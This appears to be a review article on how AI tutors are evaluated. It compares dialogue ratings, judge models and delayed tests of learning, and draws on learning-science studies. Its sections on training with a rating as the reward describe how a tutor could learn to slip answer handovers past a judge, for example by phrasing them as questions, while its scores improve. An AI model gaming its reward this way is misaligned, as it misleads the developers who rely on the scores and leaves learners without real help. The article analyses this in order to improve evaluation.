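# Do AI tutors teach? Dialogue quality, rewards and tests of what learners can do alone

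## What an AI tutor is meant to change, and what is usually measured

An AI tutor is a system built on a language model that helps a learner through conversation. The learner types a question or an attempt at a problem, and the tutor replies with an explanation, a hint, a question or a correction. Conversational tutoring programs existed before language models, but their developers had to write every piece of subject knowledge and every feedback rule by hand, according to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of the field by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026). A developer can now create a fluent tutor with a single prompt.

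Khan Academy, an American non-profit that publishes free lessons and exercises, launched its tutor Khanmigo in 2023. In August 2025 Google launched Guided Learning, a mode of its Gemini chatbot that prompts students with step-by-step questions instead of giving them an answer. In November 2026 Google began adding it to Google Classroom worldwide, for schools that already allow Gemini (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). It will be the default chatbot there (Meltzer, 2026, *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes*). OpenAI's equivalent, study mode in ChatGPT, runs on written instructions that the company drew up with teachers, scientists and experts in pedagogy, according to its *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026).

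It is harder to say how many learners use these systems as tutors. In a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, cited in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, 54% of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school, but that includes students who have a chatbot write their homework. Khan Academy's annual report for 2024–25, *Imagine a world where every learner thrives*, gives 2.0 million Khanmigo users, but that includes everyone who had access, and nearly half were teachers. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," the founder, Sal Khan, said in a 2026 interview quoted in WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* reports that some American parents want AI out of classrooms altogether, and that one of their complaints is the unclear benefit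 to students.

### Two tutors and one equation

Two pupils, Ana and Tom, each need to solve 3(x − 2) = 12, and each has an AI tutor.

Ana's tutor tells her to divide both sides by 3, which gives x − 2 = 4, and then add 2 to both sides. The explanation is correct and friendly. Ana says it makes sense and copies down the last line, x = 6.

Tom's tutor asks what Tom could do to both sides first. Tom decides to multiply out the bracket, but he forgets to multiply the 2 and writes 3x − 2 = 12. The tutor asks him to check that line. Tom pauses for a long time, makes a wrong guess and gets a little irritated before he reaches x = 6.

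The next day their teacher gives both pupils 5(x + 1) = 35, on paper, with no tutor. (This equation also has the solution 6, so the teacher has to look at the working. A pupil who merely remembered yesterday's answer would write down the right number.)

One reader of the two conversations might prefer Ana's because it is clear and ends with a satisfied pupil, while another who likes questioning might prefer Tom's. Neither reader can tell whether Ana or Tom will solve the new equation, since Ana may have followed every step and Tom may have reached 6 by trying numbers. Nobody needed the value of x in the old equation, and the reason for having a tutor is to help pupils solve the new one.

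### The chain of measures

Between the tutor's first message and a skill that Ana or Tom still has next year, there are several places to take a measurement.

| Measure | In the example | What it takes | When the result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of one message | Is "divide both sides by 3" correct, clear and well timed? | A transcript and a rater | Seconds to days |
| Rating of the whole dialogue | Did the tutor find Tom's mistake and respond to it? | A longer transcript and a more careful rater | Seconds to days |
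| Learner's activity and satisfaction | How much of the work did Ana do, and did Ana like it? | Usage logs, a short survey | The same day |
| Success on the tutored problem | Did the pupil reach x = 6? | Usage logs | End of the session |
| Unaided test on a held-out exercise | Can the pupil solve 5(x + 1) = 35 alone? | Real learners, a new exercise, a comparison group, no access to AI | Minutes to a day or so later |
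| Delayed test | Can the pupil solve a similar equation next month? | The same learners again | Weeks to months |
| Far transfer | Does the pupil use the method where nobody mentions equations? | New tasks, and agreement on what counts as far | Usually last, if at all |

The two kinds of rating measure *dialogue quality*, which is how good the tutor's messages look to a rater, regardless of what the learner learns. Success on the tutored problem is *assisted performance*, because the tutor was there. In the unaided test and the measures that follow it, the learner works without the tutor or any other AI. A *held-out* exercise is one that neither the learner nor the tutor saw during tutoring.

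Measures of learner activity range from message counts to measures much closer to learning. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), a study of programming students, compares each piece of tutor feedback with the student's next code revision. One score is the share of feedback sentences the student acted on, and another is the share of those the student applied correctly. These scores are much more informative than a satisfaction survey, but they measure work done with the feedback still on the screen.

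*Near transfer* means solving a new problem with the same structure as the practised one. Going from 3(x − 2) = 12 to 5(x + 1) = 35 is near transfer, because the numbers and a sign change while the method stays the same. *Far transfer* means using the skill where the structure, topic or setting differs. For example, Tom might have to work out the price of a cinema ticket when five friends each buy a ticket and a 2-dollar drink and pay 45 dollars in all. He has to recognise that the problem can be written as 5(x + 2) = 45 before he can use the method he practised.

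Barnett and Ceci (2002) argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* that because researchers kept comparing unlike cases, a century of research had failed to settle whether far transfer occurs. They laid out nine dimensions along which a test can differ from the practice. Three concern what the learner carries over: the kind of skill, the kind of change in performance, and the demands on memory. The other six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting, and the form of the task. They concluded that a single figure for the size of far transfer is misguided, so anyone claiming that a tutor does or does not produce it has to specify in which respects the test is far from the practice. By this scheme, even Ana's equation the next day is some distance from the practice, because a night has passed and Ana works alone, on paper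 instead of in the chat window.

### What each measure costs, and how long it takes

The early measures take little effort mostly because no learner has to come back. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine its team uses at Khan Academy. In one check, which needs no pupils, the team runs each new version of the tutor on 63 saved real conversations in which Khanmigo gave away the final answer, to see whether it does so again.

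Human raters are expensive, so developers increasingly replace them with a *judge model*, a language model that scores a tutor's messages against written criteria. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) presents a small judge model as an alternative to human evaluation, which it describes as costly and hard to scale. The small model was trained on 1,450 tutoring conversations with the help of a much larger model, and it scores tutors on four qualities, including whether they locate the student's mistake.

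Khan Academy also uses a simple version of the unaided test, which Udeshi and colleagues call next-item correctness. It records whether a student who has used Khanmigo in a set of exercises gets the next item in that set right without its help. This measures near transfer in real learners, and it is better evidence than most developers collect. But the next item comes in the same session, so the result is little evidence of what the student will be able to do a week later. The measure also excludes students who ask Khanmigo for help again, so the figure could rise if a version of the tutor made weaker students more dependent on it.

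Next-item correctness is also a noisier measure than response time. In a five-day test with 352,000 conversations, Khan Academy found that one change to Khanmigo cut the time to a full response by 32.7% (±1.0). Another change showed the tutor a summary of the student's recent attempts. The estimated increase in next-item correctness was 3.37% (±3.79), a range that includes zero even though the test had 608,000 conversations.

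Measuring anything further along the chain requires a trial, with participants, a comparison group and an exam. To test study mode, OpenAI recruited more than 300 college students, quizzed them, had them study in nominally 40-minute sessions, and then set them exams in two subjects. The Guided Learning trial that Rojas describes lasted eight weeks and involved 1,763 students, 12 schools and Sierra Leone's education ministry. An independent trial of Khanmigo ran for two school years, and Khan commented on it in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* in August 2026, three years after the tutor's launch. Udeshi and colleagues ran over 40 experiments on Khanmigo in five months, so the version pupils use at the start of a two-year trial has probably been replaced by the time the results are published.

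A developer who has to choose between two versions within days will therefore use ratings, logs and perhaps performance on the next item. Most published research stops at about the same point, although later measures do not always agree with the earlier ones. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review of 20 causal studies, found that AI tools improve students' performance while students have them, but that the effects are mixed once students work alone. An update that November by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, covering 52 studies, added that students often report a better experience without learning more, and that no study yet shows whether gains last over longer periods.

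### Effect sizes

Trials use different tests, so four extra points in one trial and four in another may mean quite different things. Researchers get round this by dividing the difference between the groups by the *standard deviation* (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average:

effect size = (average of tutored group − average of comparison group) / SD

Suppose the comparison group averages 60 points with an SD of 16, and the tutored group averages 64. The effect is 4/16 = 0.25 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average tutored pupil scores higher than about 60% of the comparison group, while the average untutored pupil scores higher than 50%. If the pupils had been more alike, with an SD of 8, the same four-point difference would be an effect of 0.5 SD. An effect size therefore depends on who took the test as well as on what the tutor did.

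There is some disagreement about whether 0.25 SD is a large effect. The gain in Sierra Leone was 0.258 SD, which Rojas, following Google DeepMind's summary, equates with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning. That conversion assumes pupils ordinarily gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD a year. Where pupils ordinarily learn faster, the same effect equals fewer months of learning. *StudentBench* (2026), which compares AI and human tutors for the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate school, treats two kinds of tutoring as equivalent if their effects differ by less than 0.25 SD. That margin is about the size of the Sierra Leone gain, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because *StudentBench* uses the SD of learning gains rather than of scores.

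### Judging a tutor and training one

A *proxy* is a measure used in place of the real goal because it is easier to obtain. If the goal is a lasting skill, every measure short of the delayed test is a proxy, though some are closer than others. Udeshi and colleagues explicitly justify theirs by reasoning that a good tutor gets students to engage, engagement leads to skill, and skill shows up in standardised tests.

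Their own experiments suggest that such links can be weak. They track *handover*, where the tutor gives the solution or leaves the student only trivial work, by counting how often Khanmigo gives the final answer before the student has submitted one. A change to Khanmigo's instructions cut that count by 85.5%, but the judge model's measure of students' engagement fell by 18%, apparently because more students kept asking for the answer. Moving the tutor to a newer language model cut the count by nearly 97%, but next-item correctness does not appear among the significant changes from that move.

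A proxy can be used to evaluate a finished tutor or to train one. In training, the proxy becomes the *reward*, the number a training procedure tries to raise by changing the tutor's behaviour. The tutor writes replies, a judge model or a formula scores them, and the procedure adjusts the tutor to make high-scoring replies more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Nobody can wait a month for a delayed test after each reply, so there is even more reason to use early measures in training than in evaluation.

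The same flaw in a proxy does more harm in training than in evaluation. Khan Academy's judge model, which detects when a tutor gives away the answer, misses 29% of such cases and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. If the tutor gave away the answer in 100 of 1,000 conversations, the judge would catch 71 and wrongly flag 27, for a total of 98, close to the true count. That is good enough for evaluation, and Udeshi and colleagues correct their figures for the known error rates anyway.

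Suppose a developer trained a tutor to avoid whatever this judge flags, and the judge tended to miss handovers phrased as questions, such as "So what is 4 + 2?" Training would penalise the plain handovers but not the disguised ones, which might well become more common because they get the pupil to the answer without a penalty. The judge's count would fall towards zero even though Ana was still only adding 4 and 2, and the judge's old error rates would no longer apply to the new tutor. Adak and colleagues describe a general trade-off between frequent, immediate rewards, which are easy to learn from and easy to game, and delayed outcomes, which are closer to learning but noisy.

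Many cases lie in between. Khan Academy keeps the versions that score well on its metrics and discards the rest, which is a slower way of selecting by proxy, though it does not describe training a model on those metrics. OpenAI is building automatic graders for conversations and longer-term tests of students, and intends to use them both to measure learning and to improve its models. The unaided test must also be hidden from the tutor, which could otherwise drill students on the questions. *StudentBench* gave its AI tutors each student's mistakes from the first test, but withheld the second test and forbade the tutors to speculate about its contents.

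## Why a good conversation can leave no lasting skill

Psychologists noticed the gap between practice and skill long before AI tutors existed. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on it. The paper defines *performance* as what an observer can measure during practice or straight afterwards, and *learning* as the relatively permanent change that lets a person remember something later and use it in new circumstances. By these definitions, Tom's reaching x = 6 with his tutor is performance, and so is anything he solves alone two minutes after closing the chat.

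Learning can happen without any improvement in performance. In a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik, one group of rats explored a maze for ten days without finding any food at the end, and made as many errors as rats that never got food. When the experimenters started putting food in on day 11, the group's errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had found food from the start, so the group must have been learning the maze before then. The opposite case matters more for tutoring. Some ways of practising raise scores during practice but lower them afterwards.

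### Practice scores and later scores

In 2007 Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor taught college students to find the volumes of four obscure solids. The formulas look alike. A spherical cone has volume 2πr²h/3, a spheroid 4πr²h/3, a half cone 7πr²h/3 and a wedge πr²h/2. One group practised in blocks, doing four problems on each solid before moving to the next. The other group worked through the same problems in mixed order. Both groups saw the full solution after each problem and took a test a week later.

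| | Correct in practice | Correct a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked practice | 89% | 20% |
| Mixed practice | 60% | 63% |

Anyone watching the practice sessions would have picked the blocked schedule, and would have been badly wrong.

A student who has just done three spheroid problems knows which formula the fourth needs before reading it. Blocked practice therefore trains students to put numbers into a formula but not to choose the formula, which they must do on the test. Spacing could also explain the benefit of mixing, since mixing spreads the problems on each solid over a longer time, and spacing alone is known to help memory. Taylor and Rohrer (2010), in *The Effect of Interleaving Practice*, therefore held the spacing fixed in an experiment with children. Mixing again lowered practice scores but doubled scores on a test the next day. The children's errors suggested that mixing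 had made them better at matching each problem to its procedure.

An AI tutor can take away the choice of method more thoroughly than a worksheet can. When Ana's tutor told her to divide both sides by 3, she did it correctly, but she didn't have to decide that division was the right step.

Even a test taken without help can lead a developer to choose the wrong teaching method if it comes too soon after the lesson. In a 2006 experiment by Roediger and Karpicke, students read a passage and then either reread it or wrote down whatever they could remember, with no feedback. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled 81% of the ideas and the students who had written from memory recalled 75%. After two days the order had reversed, with 54% for the rereaders and 68% for the others, and after a week it was 42% and 56%.

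No fixed delay before a test guarantees a correct result. In an experiment by Shea and Morgan on arm movements, which Soderstrom and Bjork also describe, people who practised in blocks were faster during training, but their advantage had gone after ten minutes. How soon the faster group falls behind seems to depend on the task. Khan Academy measures performance on the next item, when these experiments give the least reason to think a gain will last.

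### The feeling of having learned

Learners make the same mistake about themselves. In a study commissioned by the British postal service, workers who spread their practice at typing postcodes over more days retained the skill better than those who crammed. But they were less satisfied with the training because they felt they were falling behind, which was true during training. In a 2004 experiment by Koriat and colleagues, students studied pairs of words and predicted how many they would recall. Their predictions were about the same whether they expected the test immediately, after a day or after a week, but actual recall fell steeply with the delay. Students did predict better recall for pairs of related words, which feel easier during study.

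A smooth explanation also makes material feel easy. In 2013 Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two short videos in which an instructor delivered the same script. In one the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke fluently; in the other the instructor hunched over notes and read haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember much more than those who saw the halting one, but remembered hardly any more. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, later reported the same pattern with more complex lessons. These experiments show that a more polished explanation can raise learners' confidence without improving their learning. Halting delivery did not help the students either, so the results don't support making an AI tutor clumsy.

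Those videos differed only in delivery. Deslauriers et al. (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, changed what the students had to do. They randomly assigned students in a large introductory physics course to two rooms. One room had an active lesson on static equilibrium while the other had a lecture, and the rooms swapped formats for the next topic, fluids. Both formats used the same content and handouts. In the lecture, an experienced, highly rated instructor showed students how to solve each problem. In the active lesson, students tried each problem in small groups before getting the solution. Students learned more from the active lessons but felt that they had learned less.

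Deslauriers et al. think the students took the extra mental effort as a sign that the lesson was going badly. Interviews are consistent with this explanation. Some students called the active lessons "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their errors, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. Deslauriers told the same outlet that an hour after a star teacher's lecture, students are "not going to remember it."

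This result does not hold everywhere. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024) ran a similar swap with 146 second-year medical students and adapted the same survey. The students scored 0.27 SD higher after the active session, and this time they also felt they had learned more (by 0.56 SD). The test writers never saw the lesson materials, and the instructors never saw the test. Students with lower grades the previous year accounted for nearly all of the gain in scores.

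Familiarity is a plausible reason why students' feeling of learning went in opposite directions in physics and medicine. The medical students had already done team-based learning in their first year, and Deslauriers et al. note that students can discover the value of active work over a semester. The medical version was also gentle, with a minute or two of discussion before the instructor explained the answer. However, *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in courses with little. This is only an association, and the courses may have differed in other ways. I would not conclude from these results that pleasant lessons teach badly.

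The relation between satisfaction and learning is positive in some groups of students and negative in others, so a developer cannot tell from satisfaction scores alone which version of a tutor teaches more.

### Student ratings of teachers

Universities have judged teachers by student ratings for decades, which is the nearest precedent for judging tutors by how well they come across. These ratings are hard to check because students usually choose their teachers. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided this problem by using records from the United States Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. All professors teaching a course use the same syllabus and exam, and in mathematics they divide the marking by question, so a lenient professor cannot favour their own class. Students must also take the follow-on courses, so even those who had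 a poor professor in introductory calculus go on to Calculus II and six engineering courses.

The records cover 10,534 students. Professors whose students did well in the introductory calculus exam tended to get better ratings, but their students tended to do worse in later courses. Students of less experienced instructors without a doctorate did better on the introductory exam, while students of more experienced instructors did better later. The calculus professor who ranked last for students' later achievement ranked sixth in student ratings and seventh on the introductory exam.

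Carrell and West note that every professor saw the exam in advance and had to decide how much time to spend on things that raise the current score but may have little lasting value. They could not observe the lessons, so they are inferring that this choice explains the result. Students of a demanding first professor may instead have picked up better study habits. Under either explanation, exam scores can mislead as well as ratings. Students sat the introductory exam alone, at the end of a whole course, yet those whose professors raised scores on it tended to do worse in later courses.

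Other research on ratings compares parallel sections of a course that share a final exam. In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled such studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between the ratings teachers received and their sections' exam results. In 2017 Bob Uttl and colleagues reanalyzed the evidence and argued that small studies with high correlations had inflated Cohen's figure, and that the larger studies show almost no relation.

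A correlation near zero does not fully rule out a link between ratings and learning, because exam averages are noisy. Carrell and West cite school studies in which a teacher one SD better than average raises pupils' scores by about 0.1 SD. In a class of 20, chance differences in who is enrolled move the average by about 1/√20 = 0.22 SD, more than twice as much. The observed averages vary with an SD of √(0.1² + 0.22²), about 0.245, so the noise multiplies any true correlation by 0.1/0.245, or about 0.4. A true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.12, which would be indistinguishable from zero in a study of thirty sections. The evidence against a strong link is therefore good, but studies could easily have missed a modest one. This noise cannot explain a reliably negative relation like the one at the Air Force Academy.

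### Too little help and too much

A tutor has to balance giving help against withholding it, a problem Koedinger and Aleven (2007) called the *assistance dilemma*. As *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) restates it, giving information makes the student's work accurate and quick, while withholding it makes the student produce the solution and draw on what they already know. A tutor that helps too much does the student's work, but one that helps too little leaves the student stuck.

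Even wrong attempts can be useful. In experiments that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people saw a word such as "whale" and had to guess its partner, "mammal", before seeing it. Nearly everybody guessed wrong, but they later remembered the pair better than people who had only read it. However, they were shown the right answer after guessing. If Tom had written 3x − 2 = 12 with nobody to send him back to that line, he would have practised an error.

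A crude model shows why no single amount of help is right. Suppose a pupil can already do a share s of what a step requires, and the tutor supplies a share h. Let the chance that the pupil completes the step be s + h (at most 1), and let the pupil learn in proportion to the share the tutor left undone, 1 − h. Expected learning is then

(s + h)(1 − h),

which is largest at h = (1 − s)/2. For a beginner with s = 0.2 the best amount of help is 0.4, and for a pupil with s = 0.8 it is 0.1. Giving the stronger pupil the beginner's dose cuts expected learning from 0.81 to 0.60, and giving the beginner the stronger pupil's dose cuts it from 0.36 to 0.27. Real learning is surely messier, but the tutor's difficulty is the same: it has to work out s from a few typed lines.

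This also makes the conversation hard to rate. A rater can see that Ana's tutor told her the first step, but it is much harder to tell whether she could have found it herself, because she never got the chance to try.

### Choosing a tutor by its rating

Suppose that ratings do carry some information about learning. How much does a developer gain by picking the best-rated tutor? Write R for a tutor's rating and L for the average learning gain of its pupils, each in SDs from the average of all the tutors on offer. If the two follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, then

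L = ρR + √(1 − ρ²) · e,

where e is everything about the tutor's teaching that the rating misses. It averages zero whatever the rating, so the expected learning gain of the top-rated tutor is ρ times its expected rating. With n tutors, that expected rating is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve:

expected L of the top-rated tutor = ρ × E[maximum of n draws].

A developer who could measure learning directly and chose the best of ten tutors would expect a gain of about 1.54 standard deviations over the average tutor. Nobody knows the correlation ρ between ratings and learning for AI tutors in general, but if it is 0.3, choosing the top-rated tutor gives an expected gain of 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46. That tutor would still teach worse than the average tutor about one time in three.

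These figures are in SDs between tutors, which are much smaller than SDs between pupils. If tutors differ by as much as the schoolteachers above, one SD between tutors is 0.1 SD of pupils' scores. On a test where pupils' scores have an SD of 16 points, choosing by rating would then raise scores by about 0.7 points, and choosing by learning would raise them by about 2.5.

Adding candidates raises the expected gain only slowly. Rating a hundred tutors instead of ten raises the expected maximum rating to 2.51 and the expected gain in learning to 0.75. A developer who picks by rating would need about four million candidates to match one who picks the best of ten by learning. Measuring learning in just two tutors and keeping the better one gives an expected gain of 0.56, which is more than picking the top-rated of ten gives. That assumes a trial precise enough to tell the two apart, and with differences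 of 0.1 SD such a trial needs thousands of pupils, so ratings remain useful for rejecting bad versions without such a large trial. If ρ is negative, as it was among the calculus professors, choosing by rating is worse than choosing at random.

### Training on the rating

As long as ρ is positive, choosing the top-rated tutor helps on average, even if the correlation is weak. Training a tutor to get higher ratings is not guaranteed to help, because the correlation came from the mix of habits in existing tutors, and training changes those habits in whatever way raises the rating fastest.

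Here is an example with invented numbers. Tutors differ in E, how much of the reasoning they get the pupil to do, and in S, how smooth and complete their own explanations are. Raters like both, but they notice smoothness more:

rating = E + 3S

Smooth, complete explanations leave the pupil less to do:

learning = E − S

Suppose that among existing tutors E has an SD of 1, while S varies independently with an SD of only 0.4, perhaps because the tutors all run on similarly fluent language models. The correlation between rating and learning is then 0.31. Picking the top-rated of ten tutors raises the rating by about 2.4 units on average and learning by about 0.5.

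Training a tutor on the same rating can reduce learning. A typical training procedure changes each behaviour in proportion to its effect on the rating, so S rises three units for every unit of E. By the time the rating has risen by the same 2.4 units, E is up by 0.24 and S by 0.72, and learning has fallen by about 0.5. Choosing the top-rated of ten existing tutors produces a different mix under the same rating formula, because existing tutors vary more in E than in S. The top-rated tutor is on average about 1 unit higher in E and only 0.5 higher in S.

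This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. It affected teaching long before AI tutors. Carrell and West mention teaching to the test, and professors who inflate grades or thin out the content to improve their ratings. They also cite a proposal by Barlevy and Neal to write entirely new questions for every exam on which teachers' pay depends, which prevents one such tactic. A similar problem arises in tutor training when the reward is the pupil's success on the tutored problem with the tutor's words still in view, because, as Macina and colleagues point out, telling the pupil the answer is then the easiest way to raise the reward.

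The damage depends on how strongly training optimizes for the rating and on which ways of raising it are available to the tutor. In the example, if smoothness had no effect on learning, training would waste most of its effort but still improve learning a little. A developer who watches only the rating can't tell this case from one where smoothness harms learning, because the rating rises the same way in both.

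### Where the older findings may not carry over

Most of these experiments used word lists, short passages, arm movements or a handful of formulas, and many lasted less than an hour. None reproduced the mixture of explanation, practice and correction that a pupil gets from talking to an AI tutor about a whole algebra course. The general pattern probably applies to tutoring too, because it has appeared in so many different tasks, but the sizes of the effects (63% against 20%, for instance) can't be used to predict how large they would be with a chatbot.

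Fluency and effort were also opposed in the lecture experiments, but a conversation can combine them. A lecturer who explains everything well leaves the audience little to do, whereas an AI tutor can ask a clear, friendly question and wait for an answer. Lessons can demand more work and also feel better, as they did for the medical students.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. Air Force cadets rated professors who had taught them. Teachers often rate AI tutors, and judge models increasingly do too. Both work from transcripts and treat handing over the answer as bad practice. They should be less likely than the pupil to overrate a smooth explanation, but they may instead overrate a tutor that keeps asking questions when the pupil needed to be told something.

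These problems are probably worse with AI tutors, for two reasons. First, students in the 2007 blocked practice solved the problems themselves and saw the solution only afterwards, whereas a pupil with an AI tutor can reach every right answer without solving anything. Success in the session can therefore be an even weaker sign of skill. Second, the students in these experiments had to finish the harder version of the practice, but a pupil who finds a tutor's questions tiresome can ask another chatbot for the answer and learn nothing from the difficulty.

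## Ratings of the conversation by teachers, rubrics and models

Researchers usually judge AI tutors from transcripts. The procedure is much the same whether the raters are teachers, trained annotators or a judge model. Researchers cut a dialogue off just after the pupil has made a mistake and have several tutors write the next message. Raters score each message against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, and the researchers combine the scores into a figure for each tutor.

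Take the line where Tom multiplied out 3(x − 2) = 12 and wrote 3x − 2 = 12. Here are three possible replies, with invented scores on four common criteria (2 for yes, 1 for to some extent, 0 for no):

| Reply | Notices the mistake | Shows where it is | Gives guidance | Makes the next step clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Check that line again." | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| "Not quite. 3 times −2 is −6, so 3x − 6 = 12 and x = 6." | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
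| "The 3x is right. What should the 3 do to the 2?" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The reply closest to what Tom's tutor actually wrote gets the lowest score, even though Tom found the error after the tutor's reply. The ranking also depends on the choice of criteria. If the rubric gives two more points for not revealing the answer, the totals become 6, 6 and 9, and the full solution no longer beats "Check that line again."

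Researchers then either average each tutor's scores over many dialogues or compute a *win rate*, the share of dialogues in which the rater prefers the tutor's message to someone else's, often a human teacher's. A win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse the tutor's messages are, so a tutor that is slightly better than the teacher in 64 of 100 dialogues and badly wrong in the other 36 has a win rate of 64%.

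### Eight criteria for one message

Research groups used to choose their own criteria, so their results weren't comparable. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) merged four earlier schemes into one with eight dimensions. Besides the four in the table above, it covers whether the tutor reveals the answer and whether its reply is consistent with what the student has written, has an encouraging tone, and sounds human.

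They applied it to 192 mathematics dialogues, which they call MRBench. Each dialogue has replies from seven language models and an expert human tutor, and 60 also have a reply from a novice tutor. In the other 132 dialogues, the student is a language model that human teachers tutored for an earlier dataset. The table gives the percentage of replies that received the desired label.

| Tutor | Notices mistake | Locates it | Withholds answer | Guides | Clear next step | Encouraging |
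|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (60 dialogues) | 43 | 17 | 80 | 12 | 2 | 90 |
| Expert | 76 | 63 | 91 | 67 | 76 | 92 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 84 | 53 | 76 | 46 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94 | 84 | 81 | 77 | 74 | 16 |

The novices' replies were kind but vague ("this is a good try"). GPT-4 was good at finding the mistake but gave away the answer in 47% of its replies, leaving the student little to do. The large Llama model scored higher than the human experts on noticing mistakes, locating them and giving guidance. If these scores measured teaching ability, a model released in 2024 would already have been better than an expert at several central parts of teaching.

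In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025) later compared replies from 296 dialogues labelled under the same scheme. They added up each reply's four scores, as in Tom's example, and compared the total with the average for all replies to the same mistake. Experts scored clearly above average and novices well below it, while the larger models came close to the experts. The study covered the same seven models, so its results describe an old generation of models.

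They also looked at which features of a reply were associated with high ratings. Pressing the student to get the answer right had a strong positive association (a coefficient of 0.59), and pressing for reasons had a weaker one (0.21). Both fit most theories of good teaching, and the models did less of both than the experts. But varied vocabulary had the largest positive coefficient (0.65). Abdulsalam and Aroyehun suggest that varied wording may reflect fuller explanations. Raters may also be partly responding to good prose, which is much less useful for judging a tutor for ten-year-olds. The length of the reply had no detectable association with its rating, and politeness had a slightly negative one.

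### How far raters agree

Two raters can agree often simply because most replies deserve the same label. Researchers therefore report *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The statistic κ measures how much raters agree beyond chance. If two raters agree on 86% of replies and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is (0.86 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.65. Maurya and colleagues' four annotators reached a κ of 0.65 in a pilot, and pairs of them reached 0.71 on part of the full collection. Both values conventionally count as substantial agreement.

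All four annotators had postgraduate degrees in computer science and had trained together on the same guidelines. Maurya and colleagues did not require teaching experience because they thought anyone comfortable with school mathematics could judge the replies as a potential user would. The kappa values therefore show that people can apply the guidelines consistently, but teachers might still reject the labels.

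Judge models have to reproduce such labels without the training session. In 2025 BEA, a workshop on language technology in education, ran a competition to build automatic judges for the four criteria in Tom's table. More than 50 teams took part, and the organisers tested their systems on 1,547 labelled replies. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) reports results in macro F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and weights rare and common labels equally. The best scores were 71.8 for whether the tutor noticed the mistake and 70.9 for a clear next step, but only 59.8 for locating the mistake and 58.3 for guidance.

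Accuracy, the share of replies for which a system's label matches the human label, is easier to interpret. The best system's accuracy was 71% on guidance, the criterion that comes closest to measuring whether the tutor taught anything. Always giving the most common label would have scored 53%.

The judges' error rates also varied by tutor. Averaged over all the teams' entries, judges disagreed with the human labels on 20% of GPT-4's replies, 37% of the human experts' and 42% of those from a small Llama model. Such differences can make equally good tutors appear unequal. Suppose two tutors each write good replies 70% of the time, and a judge mislabels 20% of the first tutor's replies and 42% of the second's, good and bad alike. The judge would then rate 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 62% of the first tutor's replies as good, and 0.7 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.42 = 53% of the second's. Rating more replies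 would not remove this false difference and would make it look more certain.

Sometimes the human label is doubtful. The hardest dialogue in the competition was about a picnic where seven people share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and "each person gets the same number of each dessert." The student worked out 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies each, but objected that these were not the same number. The human expert replied that the answer should be 18. GPT-4 and the large Llama model both told the student that 6, 9 and 3 was correct, which adds up to 18, yet the annotators gave both replies a "no" on all four criteria. Kochmar and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the problem's ambiguous wording. A judge model that rated those two replies more favorably would have lost points in the competition, even though its ratings would be hard to call wrong.

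### A small model trained to prefer expert teachers

A developer can also train a model specifically to recognise good tutoring, as Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, did. They started from pairs of replies to the same student. In each pair, the preferred reply had more of the desired features, such as a guiding question, and the rejected one had fewer or gave away part of the solution. The model gives every reply a score r, and training reduces the loss

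loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. (The full version has an optional margin for pairs that differ a lot.) If the model scores both replies equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred reply leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. After thousands of pairs, the model tends to give higher scores to replies that resemble the preferred ones.

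In a test on 482 cases where an expert teacher had improved a novice's reply, the trained model scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time. General-purpose language models acting as judges stayed below 70% even with detailed instructions, and existing models trained to recognise good chatbot answers did little better than chance. The qualities of a good tutor's reply seem quite different from those of a good chatbot answer, which is a reason to distrust an off-the-shelf judge.

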